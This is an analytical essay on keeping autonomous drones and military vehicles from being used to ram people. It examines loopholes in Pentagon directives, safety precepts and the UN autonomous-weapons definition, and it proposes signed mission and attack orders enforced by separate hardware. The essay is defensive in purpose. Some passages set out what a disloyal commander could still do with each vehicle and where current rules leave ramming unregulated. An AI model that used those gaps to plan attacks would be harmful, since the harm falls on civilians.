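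Whether termination is acceptable depends heavily on how often it happens by mistake. Suppose a five-kilogram drone endangers two square meters when it falls at random in a city with 5,000 people outdoors per square kilometer. The chance that it hits someone is about 1 in 100. If 10,000 drones were about to attack the city and all their flights were terminated, the falling drones would hit about 100 people, which could be far better than letting the attack continue. But if ordinary radio failures ended 10,000 flights over the city in a year, the falling drones would hit the same number of people without preventing any attack. A drone that loses its signal should therefore normally circle and then return. Termination makes more sense for an aircraft that is about to cross a hard boundary and has stopped responding to its backup.

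## Where military directives, safety standards and treaty texts draw the line

Engineers can build a monitor that keeps a vehicle within limits, but armed forces probably won't fit one to every drone and truck unless a rule requires it. Most of the relevant rules cover weapons, and a vehicle that kills by ramming may not count as a weapon.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets on its own once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers both kinds from design to use, whether the force they apply is lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic.

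The directive also has seven exclusions, two of which matter for ramming. It excludes "unarmed platforms", whether autonomous or not, and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". If someone orders a drone with nothing on board to fly into a person, whether the directive applies depends on what "unarmed" means.

On the narrow reading, an unarmed platform is one that carries no weapon. This is the ordinary meaning of "unarmed", and the exclusion makes no exception based on what the platform does. Lawyers also usually prefer a reading that makes no clause redundant. If "unarmed platforms" meant only platforms that are not weapon systems, the exclusion would be redundant, because another item in the list already excludes everything that is not a weapon system.

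On the wide reading, a vehicle used to strike a target is itself the weapon, so it is not unarmed. A collision is literally kinetic force. The definition of an autonomous weapon system is based on selecting and engaging targets and does not mention explosives. The directive also expressly covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and some guided munitions kill by impact alone. The R9X missile has blades instead of a warhead, but few people would call it unarmed.

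The glossary leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the department's general dictionary of military terms. That dictionary has long described a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and means of delivery needed to use them, which leaves open what counts as a "weapon".

The wide reading is much stronger for interceptors such as the Bumblebee, which the Pentagon buys to destroy targets by hitting them. The redundancy argument against that reading is fairly weak, since drafters often include overlapping exclusions for clarity. The narrow reading is stronger for a supply truck, because nobody designed or bought the truck to hit anything. Even if ordering the truck into a crowd makes it a weapon system, the order comes too late for the directive's reviews and tests.

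| Vehicle and order | If "unarmed" means carrying no weapon | If "unarmed" means not used as a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor bought to ram hostile drones | Excluded | Covered |
| Self-driving supply truck ordered into a crowd | Excluded | Arguably covered once someone gives the order |
| Unarmed drone that a pilot steers into a building by remote control | Excluded | Probably still excluded, as a manually guided munition |
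| Armed drone that rams someone while its warhead stays locked | Covered | Covered |

The last row is useful to anyone designing an authorization check for a warhead. The directive covers an armed drone on either reading, so reviewers can ask what harm the drone could do with its warhead locked.

### Three approvals, with exceptions

An autonomous weapon system normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

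The three officials must all approve, but they approve a type of weapon, not each order to use it. They all work under the same defense secretary and president, so they would be a poor check on a president who wanted to misuse the force. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Several kinds of weapon, including semi-autonomous systems, are exempt from the senior review and go through ordinary procurement instead. For example, if an officer selects a building and software flies a drone into it, no senior review is necessary even on the wide reading.

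Another exception covers autonomous systems that defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The system must be for use against materiel targets (equipment rather than people). It may protect occupied bases and vehicles, or deployed vehicles with no one on board. An operator must supervise it and be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

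A ramming interceptor that guards a base against drones probably qualifies for this exception. That is reasonable for its intended targets, since the worst result of a correct interception is falling debris. But the exception depends on how the army intends to use the interceptor, not on what else it could hit, so one fast enough to break a helicopter's windshield gets the same lighter review as one that could barely dent it. Supervision may also have little effect, because the interceptors described earlier can cover their last 600 meters in 3 to 20 seconds.

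Under the directive, commanders may not use or modify these systems for purposes outside the exceptions without specific approval, but the rule does not physically prevent them from doing so.

### Rules against tampering

The directive requires weapon designers to include appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity and safety features. How strong these must be depends on what could happen if the weapon attacked something by mistake or an unauthorized party interfered with it. Reviewers check the design for these protections before formal development and confirm before fielding that the manufacturer has built them in. Testing must include realistic countermeasures by an adversary. The directive's definition of a failure includes cyberattacks, jamming, false signals and infiltration of the supply chain.

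These rules are sensible against a foreign hacker, but they do much less against a commander who is authorized to give orders. The directive does not require that weapons verify a digital signature or that more than one person approve an attack.

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do this must stop or get more instructions from an operator. These limits resemble the ones in a signed order, but a disloyal commander could set the area to cover a city center.

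One requirement could conflict with an authorization gate. Before fielding, tests must show that people can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This is a good safety rule for target-recognition software, but if the gate ran in the same software, the staff who made quick corrections could also remove the gate. The gate would therefore need separate hardware and its own, slower procedure for changes. The directive already requires retesting after changes to make sure critical safety features still work, so classifying the gate as one of those features would be a simple first step.

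### The order to revise the directive

This wording may change. In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The presidential memorandum reportedly gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09, which would have set the deadline around early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, or whether one would treat unarmed platforms differently.

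In July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions. That month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that Congress was also considering rules, though the panel's approval did not make them law.

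The Pentagon is pushing for speed with counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 5 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which buys the Bumblebee. Legal reviews continue, and completed ones go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal advisor.

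The memo responds to a real problem, since unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases. But an official who delays approval of a ramming interceptor to ask for a movement gate would now have to record the delay as a risk. The memo does not require a similar record of the risks of approving a system too soon.

### The Pentagon's safety precepts

Safety engineers use a different set of texts, which focus more on the vehicle. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), an update of a 2007 guide, contains 36 short rules, called precepts, for managing, designing and operating unmanned systems. The precepts are recommendations, but a program that departs from one should document its engineering reasons for review by the official responsible for accepting the risk.

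The guide lists five example mishaps. Three involve a weapon: firing or releasing it by accident, firing on an unintended target, and damaging one's own vehicle with it. The other two are abnormal operation and "vehicle collision". The guide therefore covers harm that a vehicle does without firing anything, but it classes the collision as an accident. Ramming a target on a commander's orders is not a mishap in this sense, because the vehicle does what its controller wants.

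| Precept | Recommendation | What it would do about ramming |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-2 | Fulfill only valid commands, and only from the control entity | Block movement commands from outsiders |
| DSP-4 | Prevent unintended release of weapons or other hazardous energy | Unclear |
| DSP-7 | Start up and change modes safely | Keep propulsion off at power-up |
| DSP-8 | Include an abort function that leads to a safe state | Let an operator stop the vehicle |
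| OSP-8 | Fire or release weapons only with consent | Nothing directly |

DSP-4 has the most promising wording. It covers the unintended release, initiation or firing of weapons "or any other form of hazardous energy", a phrase already in the draft Fornoff presented in 2018. A moving truck's kinetic energy is plainly hazardous. If the phrase covers it, designers already have a reason to guard a vehicle's motion as carefully as its weapons.

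The explanatory notes make it hard to count a vehicle's motors and steering among the systems in question. They list explosives, propellant, rocket motors, bomb racks, lasers, harmful radio waves and similar sources, which suggests stored energy that a switch can release. They also state that AI functions cannot control these systems. If the motors and steering were included, AI could not drive a vehicle, yet another precept uses autonomous navigation as an example and recommends running stability checks on a separate processor. The guide can hardly be meant to forbid autonomous navigation when it explains how to do it safely.

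DSP-4 also covers only unintended releases. Even if kinetic energy counted, the precept would apply to a truck that lurched forward because of a fault, but not to one that someone had sent into a crowd.

According to the notes to DSP-4, firing a weapon should take at least two separate messages in the right order, one to arm and one to fire. Each should result from a distinct action by the controller, and they should not both originate on the vehicle. Every weapon should have its own identifier and respond only to commands that include it. A signed order would fit into this scheme. However, both messages may come from the same person, so they protect against accidental firing but not against a disloyal operator.

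DSP-2 is broader because it applies to every command, including commands to move. The vehicle should check whether a command is valid, meaning that the vehicle is allowed or able to carry it out in its current mode. A command to drive forward is therefore valid in driving mode even if the road ahead is full of people. If a command is invalid, the vehicle should refuse it, report the refusal and go into a state chosen in advance. Commands should come from one authorized "control entity" at a time, which can be a person or software. A human in authority appoints the control entity and can withdraw the appointment.

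Together, DSP-2 and DSP-7 come fairly close to a movement gate. The notes to DSP-7 recommend keeping propulsion off until the vehicle has started up safely, and entering a safe state after losing communication for a set time. They also suggest considering an expiry time for all safety-significant commands. The main omissions are a limit on where the vehicle may go and a requirement that several people agree.

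OSP-8, the consent rule, has a narrower scope. It covers only firing and releasing weapons, and a Bumblebee does neither. Under the rule, weapons should fire only with the consent of a human, or of software applying criteria that an operator has set or verified. Launch can count as that consent, so a loitering munition may need no further approval once it is in the air. The rule's notes also require a human to consent to the start of any mission, which would include a ramming mission, but one operator's consent is enough.

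The guide also endorses the kind of monitor that NASA and the Air Force have tested. It recommends "deterministic checkpoints", where a person or simple, verifiable software can review the AI's planned actions and step in. One of its examples is an industry standard for monitors that limit how an uncrewed aircraft flies. It also recommends that vehicles be able to detect tampering with critical parts, including the engine, battery housing and munitions, and abort. Tamper sensors might detect someone fitting an improvised payload if the work disturbed one of those parts.

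Each program is supposed to write new precepts for the hazards it identifies, so a program manager could add one on deliberate ramming without waiting for a new directive. But the manager would have to justify the extra cost and delay of addressing a hazard that the guide does not mention.

### What fuze standards require

MIL-STD-1316, the American military standard for fuze safety, is much stricter than the precepts but much narrower in scope. DSP-4 refers designers to it and to separate standards for ignition systems and for hand-placed munitions.

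The standard requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming by itself. Different physical conditions must unlock them, and at least one must depend on sensing that launch has begun or has already happened. In an artillery shell, for instance, one feature might respond to the shock of firing and the other to the shell's spin. Dropping a crate of shells may produce a similar shock, but not the spin. The fuze must also delay arming until the munition is a safe distance from the people who launched it.

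The standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that the safety system fails before the arming sequence begins. If two features each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. But if they share a circuit that fails once in ten thousand times, and its failure unlocks both, the combined failure rate is about a hundred times the limit. The standard therefore requires the features to be independent. For the same reason, an authorization gate should add another lock without connecting the existing ones to a common part.

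A fuze that senses launch also makes a movement gate more useful. In the earlier example of a parked drone, a gate on the motors left some danger because the munition could still detonate where it stood. If its fuze armed only after sensing flight, keeping the drone on the ground would normally keep the fuze unarmed too. An improvised payload may lack such a fuze, because its builder has no obligation to meet the standard.

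MIL-STD-1316 addresses premature detonation, so it does not cover the airframe. Other rules govern whether the aircraft is fit to fly or may fly over a town. The fuze also arms for anyone who launches the munition properly, because the acceleration and spin that arm it do not depend on who gave the order. A munition can therefore meet every requirement of the standard and still have no authorization check.

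### The definition in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two sessions of the treaty's expert group in 2026, the first in March. At the second, which ended on September 4, the group agreed on a definition. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement by 128 countries a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

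*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, sets out the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ...". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without anyone operating it.

As in the American directive, the definition starts with a weapon. An unarmed drone that picks out a person and flies into them meets every other condition, since it selects and engages a target, may kill, and has no human operating it. But it contains no weapon unless the drone itself counts as one. The words about loss of life favor counting it, because they concern the result, but the phrase "one or more weapons and technological components" suggests that the weapon can be distinguished from the machinery around it.

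The wording changed late in the talks, in ways that affect unarmed vehicles. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, required a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. It also referred only to engaging a target, to which the final text adds loss of life. The group's chair thought "operating together" meant the same as "functionally integrated". Sari doubts this. Engineers build integrated parts to work with one another, while parts can operate together in a much looser network whose members change from one attack to the next.

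Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted as functionally integrated. Its status is less certain under the new wording. The case for counting an unarmed reconnaissance drone that finds targets for armed drones as part of the weapon system is even stronger. The definition therefore probably covers an unarmed drone that helps another machine kill, but it is doubtful that it covers the same drone when it kills someone by itself.

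A ramming interceptor that only destroys other drones does not cause loss of life when it works properly, but it may still fall under the definition, which depends on what a system is capable of. Sari thinks this broadens the definition considerably, and an interceptor may well be capable of bringing down a crewed helicopter. Governments that want to keep their interceptors out of any treaty will presumably stress the intended target, which is also the basis of the American exception for defense against materiel targets.

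Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is an older rule that may be a better basis for reviewing vehicles that could ram people. It requires parties to the protocol to check whether any new weapon, means or method of warfare is legal. Ramming people with trucks could be a method of warfare even if a truck is not a weapon. However, the government that wants the vehicle conducts the review itself, and the United States has not joined the protocol.

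None of these rules would help much against a coup. The conventional weapons treaty applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars for countries that have accepted a 2001 amendment, but not to riots or other internal disturbances. It might not apply to a government that sent drones against unarmed protesters, even if that government broke many other laws. The definition also excludes any attack in which a human operates the system, so it would not cover one officer steering a drone into a crowd.

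### The November 2026 review conference

In November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' text. Most wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Citing the Guardian, Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that more than 100 states had been pressing for a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a group that wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year.

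The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. On November 21, after an all-night session, countries failed to agree on a negotiating mandate because Russia objected. The conference instead asked them "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

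A binding treaty through this forum therefore looks unlikely before then, and the consensus rule would let Russia block one afterward. Governments could still copy the September definition into national law or a treaty negotiated elsewhere. They could settle the question of ramming by adding one sentence stating that a vehicle counts as a weapon when someone designs, modifies or uses it to strike a target. The word "uses" would cover the supply truck, but only after someone had misused it. A rule requiring a gate on the truck beforehand would have to be based on what the truck could do, judged by measures such as its mass and top speed.

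## Hazard analysis of which functions need a signed order

A rule that requires gates on vehicles before any misuse has occurred must specify which functions need them. A gate on weapons alone would not restrict an unarmed truck, but a truck that needed three officials' approval for every turn would be useless. Safety engineers have a method for deciding which commands a machine should refuse and when, and it fits this problem fairly well.

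### How STPA identifies unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangers that can arise even when no part breaks. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) treats both safety and security as control problems. A drone that kills somebody on a disloyal commander's orders may have no faulty part, so an analysis of part failures would miss the danger.

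Analysts first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, from commanders down to motors. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which the *STPA Handbook* defines as commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the handbook says that no others exist. Take an order for a drone to fly toward a village:

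- Giving the order is unsafe if the drone will attack the villagers.
- Withholding it is unsafe if the drone is an interceptor and a Shahed is about to hit the village.
- Giving it at the wrong time is unsafe if the interceptor then arrives after the Shahed.
- Stopping it too soon is unsafe if the motors cut out above the rooftops, and continuing it too long is unsafe if a child has walked into the target area.

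The context matters because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. The handbook's main example is an airliner's automatic braking, which the resulting rule forbids during a normal takeoff, when it is dangerous, and requires after landing, when it is necessary.

A gate can enforce a rule that depends on context only if it can detect that context. A drone can detect its position, height, speed and the time, but not what its commander intends.

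For security, the handbook adds the question of whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw into the controller. In a coup, the adversary is the commander entitled to use the controller, so the controller may have no flaw. The diagram therefore has to include the keyholders above the commander, and some refusals have to count as correct behavior. The handbook allows for such refusals by distinguishing control from obedience, since a component may have good reasons to disregard a command.

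The Pentagon's safety engineers have counted movement as a hazard since at least 2007, when the *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* put unintended or abnormal movement first in its list of nine top-level mishaps. Like the 2021 guide's list, it covers accidents, so it does not help much in deciding who may order a vehicle to move.

### Eight functions that an order could control

The table below is an original analysis in the style of STPA, not taken from the handbook or another published study. Engineers would have to repeat it for each real vehicle.

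| Function | What an order would specify | What stays possible without a gate | Can a check tell attack from ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the motors | Vehicle, start time and expiry | Any movement the vehicle is capable of | No, because every trip starts the same way |
| Leaving an area | Boundary, period and recovery points | Travel to any target within range | Partly. It detects a crossing but not the reason for it |
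| Speed and height near people | Limits for each zone on a map | Fast, low flight or driving in crowded places | Partly. It can compare speed and height with the map, but people move |
| Closing on a person or structure | A minimum distance, or a speed limit that falls with distance | Ramming | Often not until the last seconds |
| Power to payload mounts | Mount, payload and period | Use of any payload that needs the vehicle's power | Partly. It can recognize an approved payload but may miss one with its own battery |
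| Release and detonation | Munition, target or area, number of shots and expiry | Attack with the issued munitions | Mostly, because ordinary uses are few |
| Designating targets for other weapons | Receiving weapons, area, target types and expiry | Attacks by other weapons | Rarely, because surveillance produces the same coordinates |
| Changing maps, limits, software or keys | Exact version, vehicles and effective date | Removal of every other gate | No. It can confirm who approved a change but not what the change is for |

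Release and detonation are the easiest functions to gate. Their ordinary uses are mainly testing, disposal and dropping an unarmed bomb to save a damaged aircraft. An order could permit each of these over an empty range. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide also supports having one person request permission and another approve it. In one of its examples, an operator mistakenly requests permission to fire on friendly troops, and a superior recognizes them and refuses.

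The guide recommends isolating the vehicle's power from firing circuits until somebody intends to fire. A gate on payload power would put that step under the keyholders' control. The gate is a useful second barrier against an electrical fault, but it would not cut power to a payload with its own battery.

A gate on the motors prevents all harm that requires the vehicle to move, but STPA also requires analysts to consider the harm from refusing to let it move. Drones that cannot leave an airfield under missile attack may burn on the ground, so keyholders should pre-sign relocation orders that permit only a flight to another base.

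Limits on speed and height near people depend on knowing where the people are. A map can mark towns but not a protest that started an hour ago. The simplest solution is to treat every built-up area as occupied, though this would needlessly slow some trips through empty streets.

An unarmed drone can kill through another weapon by sending it coordinates or marking a target with a laser. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the US military's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon should cover the software that selects targets as well as the device that strikes them. The argument is sound as a matter of definition, but it would be hard to require a signed order for that software. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that drones in Ukraine often recognize targets with a cheap onboard computer while other decisions are made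 in remote data centers, so there may be no single place to put the check.

A gate on the drone also could not easily distinguish coordinates meant for artillery from those meant for an ambulance. The check makes more sense on the weapon that receives the coordinates, which would fire only if its own signed order covered that location. An old howitzer has no such gate, but its crew can refuse to fire.

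Changes to maps, limits, software or keys need the strictest control, because one update could remove every limit from a fleet, as a DJI update did with the company's no-fly blocks. An order for a change should identify the new file by a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. The change should take effect only while the vehicle is parked, and only after independent testers have had enough time to examine the file.

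In another of the 2021 guide's examples, tamper detection is off during maintenance to prevent an accidental weapon release. That protects the mechanics, but the vehicle should stay in maintenance mode until detection is back on and an inspector has checked the software.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

A check can avoid guessing a vehicle's purpose by requiring it to approach people and objects slowly enough to stop. Suppose it can brake at a rate *a*, the nearest object ahead is at distance *d*, and it must be able to stop at distance *s* from that object. If its reaction time is negligible, its speed must not exceed

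*v* = √(2*a*(*d* − *s*)).

A ground robot that brakes at 3 meters per second squared and must stop 1 meter short of a person could travel at up to 7.3 meters per second when the person was 10 meters ahead, 4.9 at 5 meters, and 2.4 at 2 meters. The robot could still deliver its cargo, but it could not ram somebody who was standing still.

This check is much easier to verify than one that recognizes people, because its sensor only has to measure distance. It would sometimes stop the robot for tall grass or dust, and it could not protect a person who stepped out suddenly. A fixed-wing aircraft would instead need a minimum distance and enough room to turn away. The check does not protect against a bomb in the cargo bed, because the bomb could still explode after the robot stopped a meter from its victims.

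### Mission orders and attack orders

Requiring a separate order for each of the eight functions would overwhelm the keyholders. Two kinds of order could cover the functions, apart from changes to the limits. This scheme is also original analysis, although it borrows from existing proposals for narrow, expiring approvals.

A mission order would let the vehicle start its motors. It would also name the approved payload and set the operating envelope, which is the area, height, speed and time within which the vehicle may move. An attack order would permit release, detonation, target designation or deliberate approach to a target.

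The vehicle would accept an attack order only if a mission order was already in force. The attack area would have to lie inside the mission area, so an attack order could never expand the area where the vehicle may go. The attack order would also have to expire no later than the mission order.

Suppose that at 6:00 three of five keyholders sign an order for an armed drone to patrol a border area for 12 hours, staying above 3,000 meters except near its airfield. At 10:40 the operator finds an enemy missile launcher. Three keyholders sign an attack order that allows that drone to fire up to two missiles within an area one kilometer across for 15 minutes. At 10:55 any unfired missiles lock again, and the patrol continues.

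The two orders can have different signatories. Two officers in the same brigade might be enough for a patrol over a training range, while a mission over the country's own cities might also require a judge's signature. The requirement can depend on location because a gate can check whether a mission's coordinates are in the capital, even though it cannot detect a coup.

Mission orders should be valid for as short a time as communications allow. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) points out that an autonomous system can act on permission that was valid when somebody granted it but no longer is. The paper proposes working out permission again from the conditions at the moment of action. That works for conditions a machine can observe, but a drone out of contact cannot receive news that a court has ruled its mission illegal. An expiry time at least limits how long the old permission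 lasts.

If a commander turns disloyal at a random moment during a 12-hour order, the drone's permission remains valid for another six hours on average. With one-hour orders, the average is 30 minutes, in which a drone flying at 50 meters per second can cover 90 kilometers. Even a short order can therefore leave enough time for an attack, so the area it covers matters as much as its expiry.

Orders that expire quickly also need a working link for renewal, and jamming could easily block that link for an hour. A drone that tries to renew every ten minutes would then fail six times in a row. If half its attempts failed at random instead, the chance of six straight failures would be only 1 in 64. An order for a long flight through jamming may have to cover the whole flight.

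Canceling an order should be easier than granting one. The handbook notes that letting several operators abort an operation directly can save time, though it may cause confusion about who is responsible. Any single keyholder could likewise be allowed to suspend a mission. A captured or disloyal keyholder could then halt the fleet, so a suspension might lapse after 30 minutes unless two others confirmed it.

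### Limits enforced by a separate chip

The mission order's limits must keep working without a radio, and someone who controls the flight software must not be able to relax them. Blycha and colleagues propose enforcing such limits on a dedicated chip. In their fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone flies in mountains where it will probably lose its link. A planner writes the mission in the military's usual format and pairs its paragraphs with exact rules that a machine can check. An officer who approves the plan also approves the rules.

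Before launch, the control center sends four rules to the chip, which tests each maneuver and blocks any that would break a rule. The chip can do this with or without a link. When contact returns, the drone sends a record of the chip's decisions and receives any cancellation. If contact does not return, the drone's permission still ends at the limits in the plan.

For armed missions, the limits would cover the area, period and types of target. The design could also require a commander and a legal officer to approve certain attacks separately, through systems run by different people. Together, these features are similar to a mission order and an attack order.

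So far this is a design with an invented example, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper. They also acknowledge that the rules do not constrain anything the drafters forgot to include. A rescue drone has to approach people, so its rules would presumably allow that. The chip would also let it fly into a stranded climber unless another rule limited its closing speed. The paper calls cancellation in a physical system a "hardware stop", but an aircraft has to respond by circling, landing or entering another safe state.

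### Three vehicles with four sets of gates

The next table, also original analysis, shows what a disloyal commander could still do with each of three vehicles without an attack order or an added payload. Gates accumulate from left to right. In this scenario, the commander controls the ordinary flight or driving software but cannot forge orders or alter the gates.

| Vehicle | Warhead only | Plus payload power | Plus motor start | Plus a limited operating envelope |
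|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed aircraft of the MQ-9 type | Crash it into a building, ram another aircraft or find targets for other weapons | Much the same, though the gate could disable a targeting laser | Nothing from the ground, but all of this during a patrol | Find targets from inside the patrol area, ram aircraft there or crash near the airfield |
| One-way attack drone | Hit a building with a locked warhead | The same, with less risk of detonation from an electrical fault | Nothing until keyholders approve a launch | Hit something inside the approved area with a locked warhead |
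| Unarmed supply robot | Everything it could do before | Everything it could do before | Nothing from the depot, but ramming during a delivery | Collide slowly with people along the route |

The Reaper benefits substantially from the warhead gate, which stops a series of missile attacks, and from the envelope, which keeps the aircraft and its fuel away from cities. A Reaper at top speed would need a margin of about 1.8 kilometers by the turning calculation used for geofences, which is small compared with a patrol area but large compared with a town. Its airfield should therefore be well away from likely targets, since the aircraft has to fly low when taking off and landing.

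For the one-way drone, the warhead gate provides most of the protection, because the explosive holds nearly all the energy. The envelope mainly limits where an authorized attack can happen. A drone with a range of 1,000 kilometers could reach anywhere in an area of about 3.1 million square kilometers. A corridor 400 kilometers long and 10 kilometers wide covers 4,000 square kilometers, or about 0.13 percent of that area. The fuze could stay locked everywhere except in a small area at the end of the corridor.

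If a rocket booster launches the drone, a gate on the drone's motor alone may not keep it on the ground. The gate would have to control the booster too.

For the supply robot, all the protection comes from the checks on motor start and the envelope. If the robot had a mass of one metric ton and a top speed of 10 meters per second, a limit of 2 meters per second near people would cut its maximum kinetic energy from 50,000 joules to 2,000. People who could not move away would still be at risk, as with the Swedish speed limits.

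Stopping a robot when its order expires can be dangerous. It might be carrying a wounded soldier under fire, or hauling ammunition across a bridge that other people need to use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends alternatives such as a lower speed or a smaller working area, because an immediate stop can endanger people when a robot is supporting somebody or holding something hazardous. The paper would allow normal operation to resume only after someone had resolved the problem and renewed the robot's authority. A supply robot could continue at walking pace to the nearest approved stopping point, then wait there for a new order.

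The gate on payload power adds the least to all three vehicles. It belongs in the design as protection against accidents, but it hardly needs its own signed order.

### When permission to navigate is permission to attack

In August, Oktenli (2026) proposed a scheme in which a jammed weapon could lose permission to attack but keep permission to navigate. Designers would list the evidence each action needs, such as a reliable position for navigation or a confirmed identity for an attack. The weapon would lose only the permissions whose evidence had failed.

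Separate permissions for circling and attacking work well for a Reaper on patrol. If its link drops, the aircraft can lock its missiles to prevent firing and safely keep circling above its minimum height, because circling is quite different from attacking.

The separation between navigation and engagement fails if the vehicle attacks by moving. Without permission to engage, a Bumblebee allowed to navigate freely can still ram a helicopter, and a supply truck can drive into a crowd. The problem is fairly minor for Oktenli's own example, a loitering munition, if the munition is light and has a working warhead gate.

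Designers could fix this by splitting navigation into travel and engagement. A vehicle with permission to travel would have to keep a set distance from people, buildings and other aircraft, or approach them slowly enough to stop. Approaching any of them too fast to stop would count as engaging and would need an attack order.

The rule on distance creates another difficulty. In Oktenli's example, the munition's satellite navigation has become unreliable, so it may be unable to measure its distance from a building on its map. Under Oktenli's principle, a vehicle whose position data fail should also be allowed to travel less freely. An aircraft could climb and circle, and a ground robot could slow down and rely on its distance sensor. The principle is sound, but not every vehicle should keep its permission to navigate.

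Oktenli's rule that permissions return only slowly is meant to stop an enemy from controlling when the weapon may fire by switching jamming on and off. But if recovery takes 30 seconds, the rule also lets an enemy keep the permission suspended indefinitely by jamming for one second in every 25, or only 4 percent of the time.

Oktenli recognizes that enemies could use jamming to create a safe area where weapons will not fire. He replies that giving a weapon full permission on bad evidence does not defeat the jamming, and that the weapon should have useful things to do in the meantime. This answer suits a patrol aircraft that can keep watching a target, but it is much less reassuring for soldiers who need an interceptor in the next ten seconds. Oktenli therefore rejects a single recovery rule for all weapons and would set a different one for short-range defense against a mass attack.

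### Jamming and decisions made in seconds

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* argues that requiring a person to approve every interception in a mass drone attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance. That is a good reason for keyholders to sign the rules for interceptors in advance, as suggested earlier, instead of approving each target.

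A base's standing attack order for its interceptors might cover the airspace within 10 kilometers, last until morning and permit attacks only on objects flying faster than 150 kilometers per hour outside marked helicopter routes. The interceptors would store the order before an enemy attack, so jamming could not block it. The 2021 guide similarly recommends that a weapon that has lost communications attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has already chosen, and that the operator's approvals expire.

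An order that covers an area and a period gives the keyholders less control over individual attacks. A friendly helicopter that left its route at high speed could become a target, and no keyholder would have time to object. That risk may be acceptable around a military base during a war, but not around a civilian airport in peacetime. The keyholders would therefore need to choose the area and period carefully, and the gate would prevent the crews from extending either.

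Enemies could also exploit a vehicle's refusals without attacking its weapons. They might fake satellite signals so that a drone registers a position outside its area, or stand in front of a supply robot that will not run into people. Comparing independent position sources would help against false signals, as NASA's Safeguard showed with two. Keyholders could sign an attack order relaxing the robot's limit on approaching people along a particular stretch of road in a combat zone. An army that adopted these gates would have to accept that some missions would still fail.

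### Added payloads and large fleets

No arrangement of signed orders fully solves the problem of an improvised payload with its own battery and fuze. A movement gate can keep the payload away from a crowd, but it provides little protection if the mission area includes the crowd.

Weighing the vehicle would catch some added loads. With extra weight, a quadcopter needs more thrust to hover and a truck sits lower on its suspension. A mission order could therefore state the payload's weight, using the kind of field that India's permission file left unused. This check would work best for a surveillance drone that always carries the same camera. It would be almost useless for a supply robot, because explosives could replace food of the same weight. Inspectors would have to look at its cargo before departure and on return. The Department of Defense warned in 2007 that a vehicle might come back with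 a hazardous device attached.

Capping the number of active vehicles would limit the small harms that add up across a large fleet, and can do more than adding another gate to each drone. If no more than 500 small quadcopters had valid mission orders at once, the earlier estimate of 300 fractured skulls from a fleet of 10,000 would fall to about 15.

An individual drone cannot count the rest of the fleet, so the cap would have to be enforced when keyholders sign orders. Every mission order would list the drones' serial numbers, and each keyholder's signing device would refuse an order that took the total above the cap. The devices would need a shared, trustworthy record of current orders. Raising the cap in a war would count as a change to the limits, so it would need the stricter approval required for such changes.

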